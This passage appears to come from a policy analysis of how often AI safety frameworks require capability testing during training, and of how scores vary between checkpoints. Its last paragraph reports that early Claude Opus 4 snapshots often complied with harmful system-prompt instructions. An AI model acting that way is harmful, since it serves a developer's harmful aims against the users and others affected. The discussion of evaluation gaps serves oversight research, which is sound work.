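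The code therefore requires tests on intermediate models but does not specify how far apart they should be, and the lighter tests need not meet the standards for full evaluations. Developers may also reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", which is hard to judge for an unstable ability without testing again. A material change in a model's capabilities or in how it tends to behave is one reason for a developer to review its framework, and this wording covers falls as well as rises.

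Other frameworks have tied testing to growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as computing power. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for one after every sixfold increase. Both companies have since revised these documents. Because these intervals are multiples, the gaps between tests are widest late in training. OLMo-3 lost and regained its arithmetic score between 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens, while the amount of training grew by less than 2 per cent.

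Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing Risk Reports on how safe its models are "at the time of publication". In its recommendations for the whole industry, the policy notes that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so not every release would need its own. This is reasonable if the models in a category have similar abilities, but checkpoints of the same model can differ sharply.

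Anthropic's February 2025 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives results for six snapshots from different points in training. Some did better on tests related to weapons and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work, and Anthropic counted all of their scores in its final assessment.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports that early snapshots often complied with harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Later training largely removed this tendency. The behaviour was not transient in the strict sense, because Anthropic changed the training to remove it.
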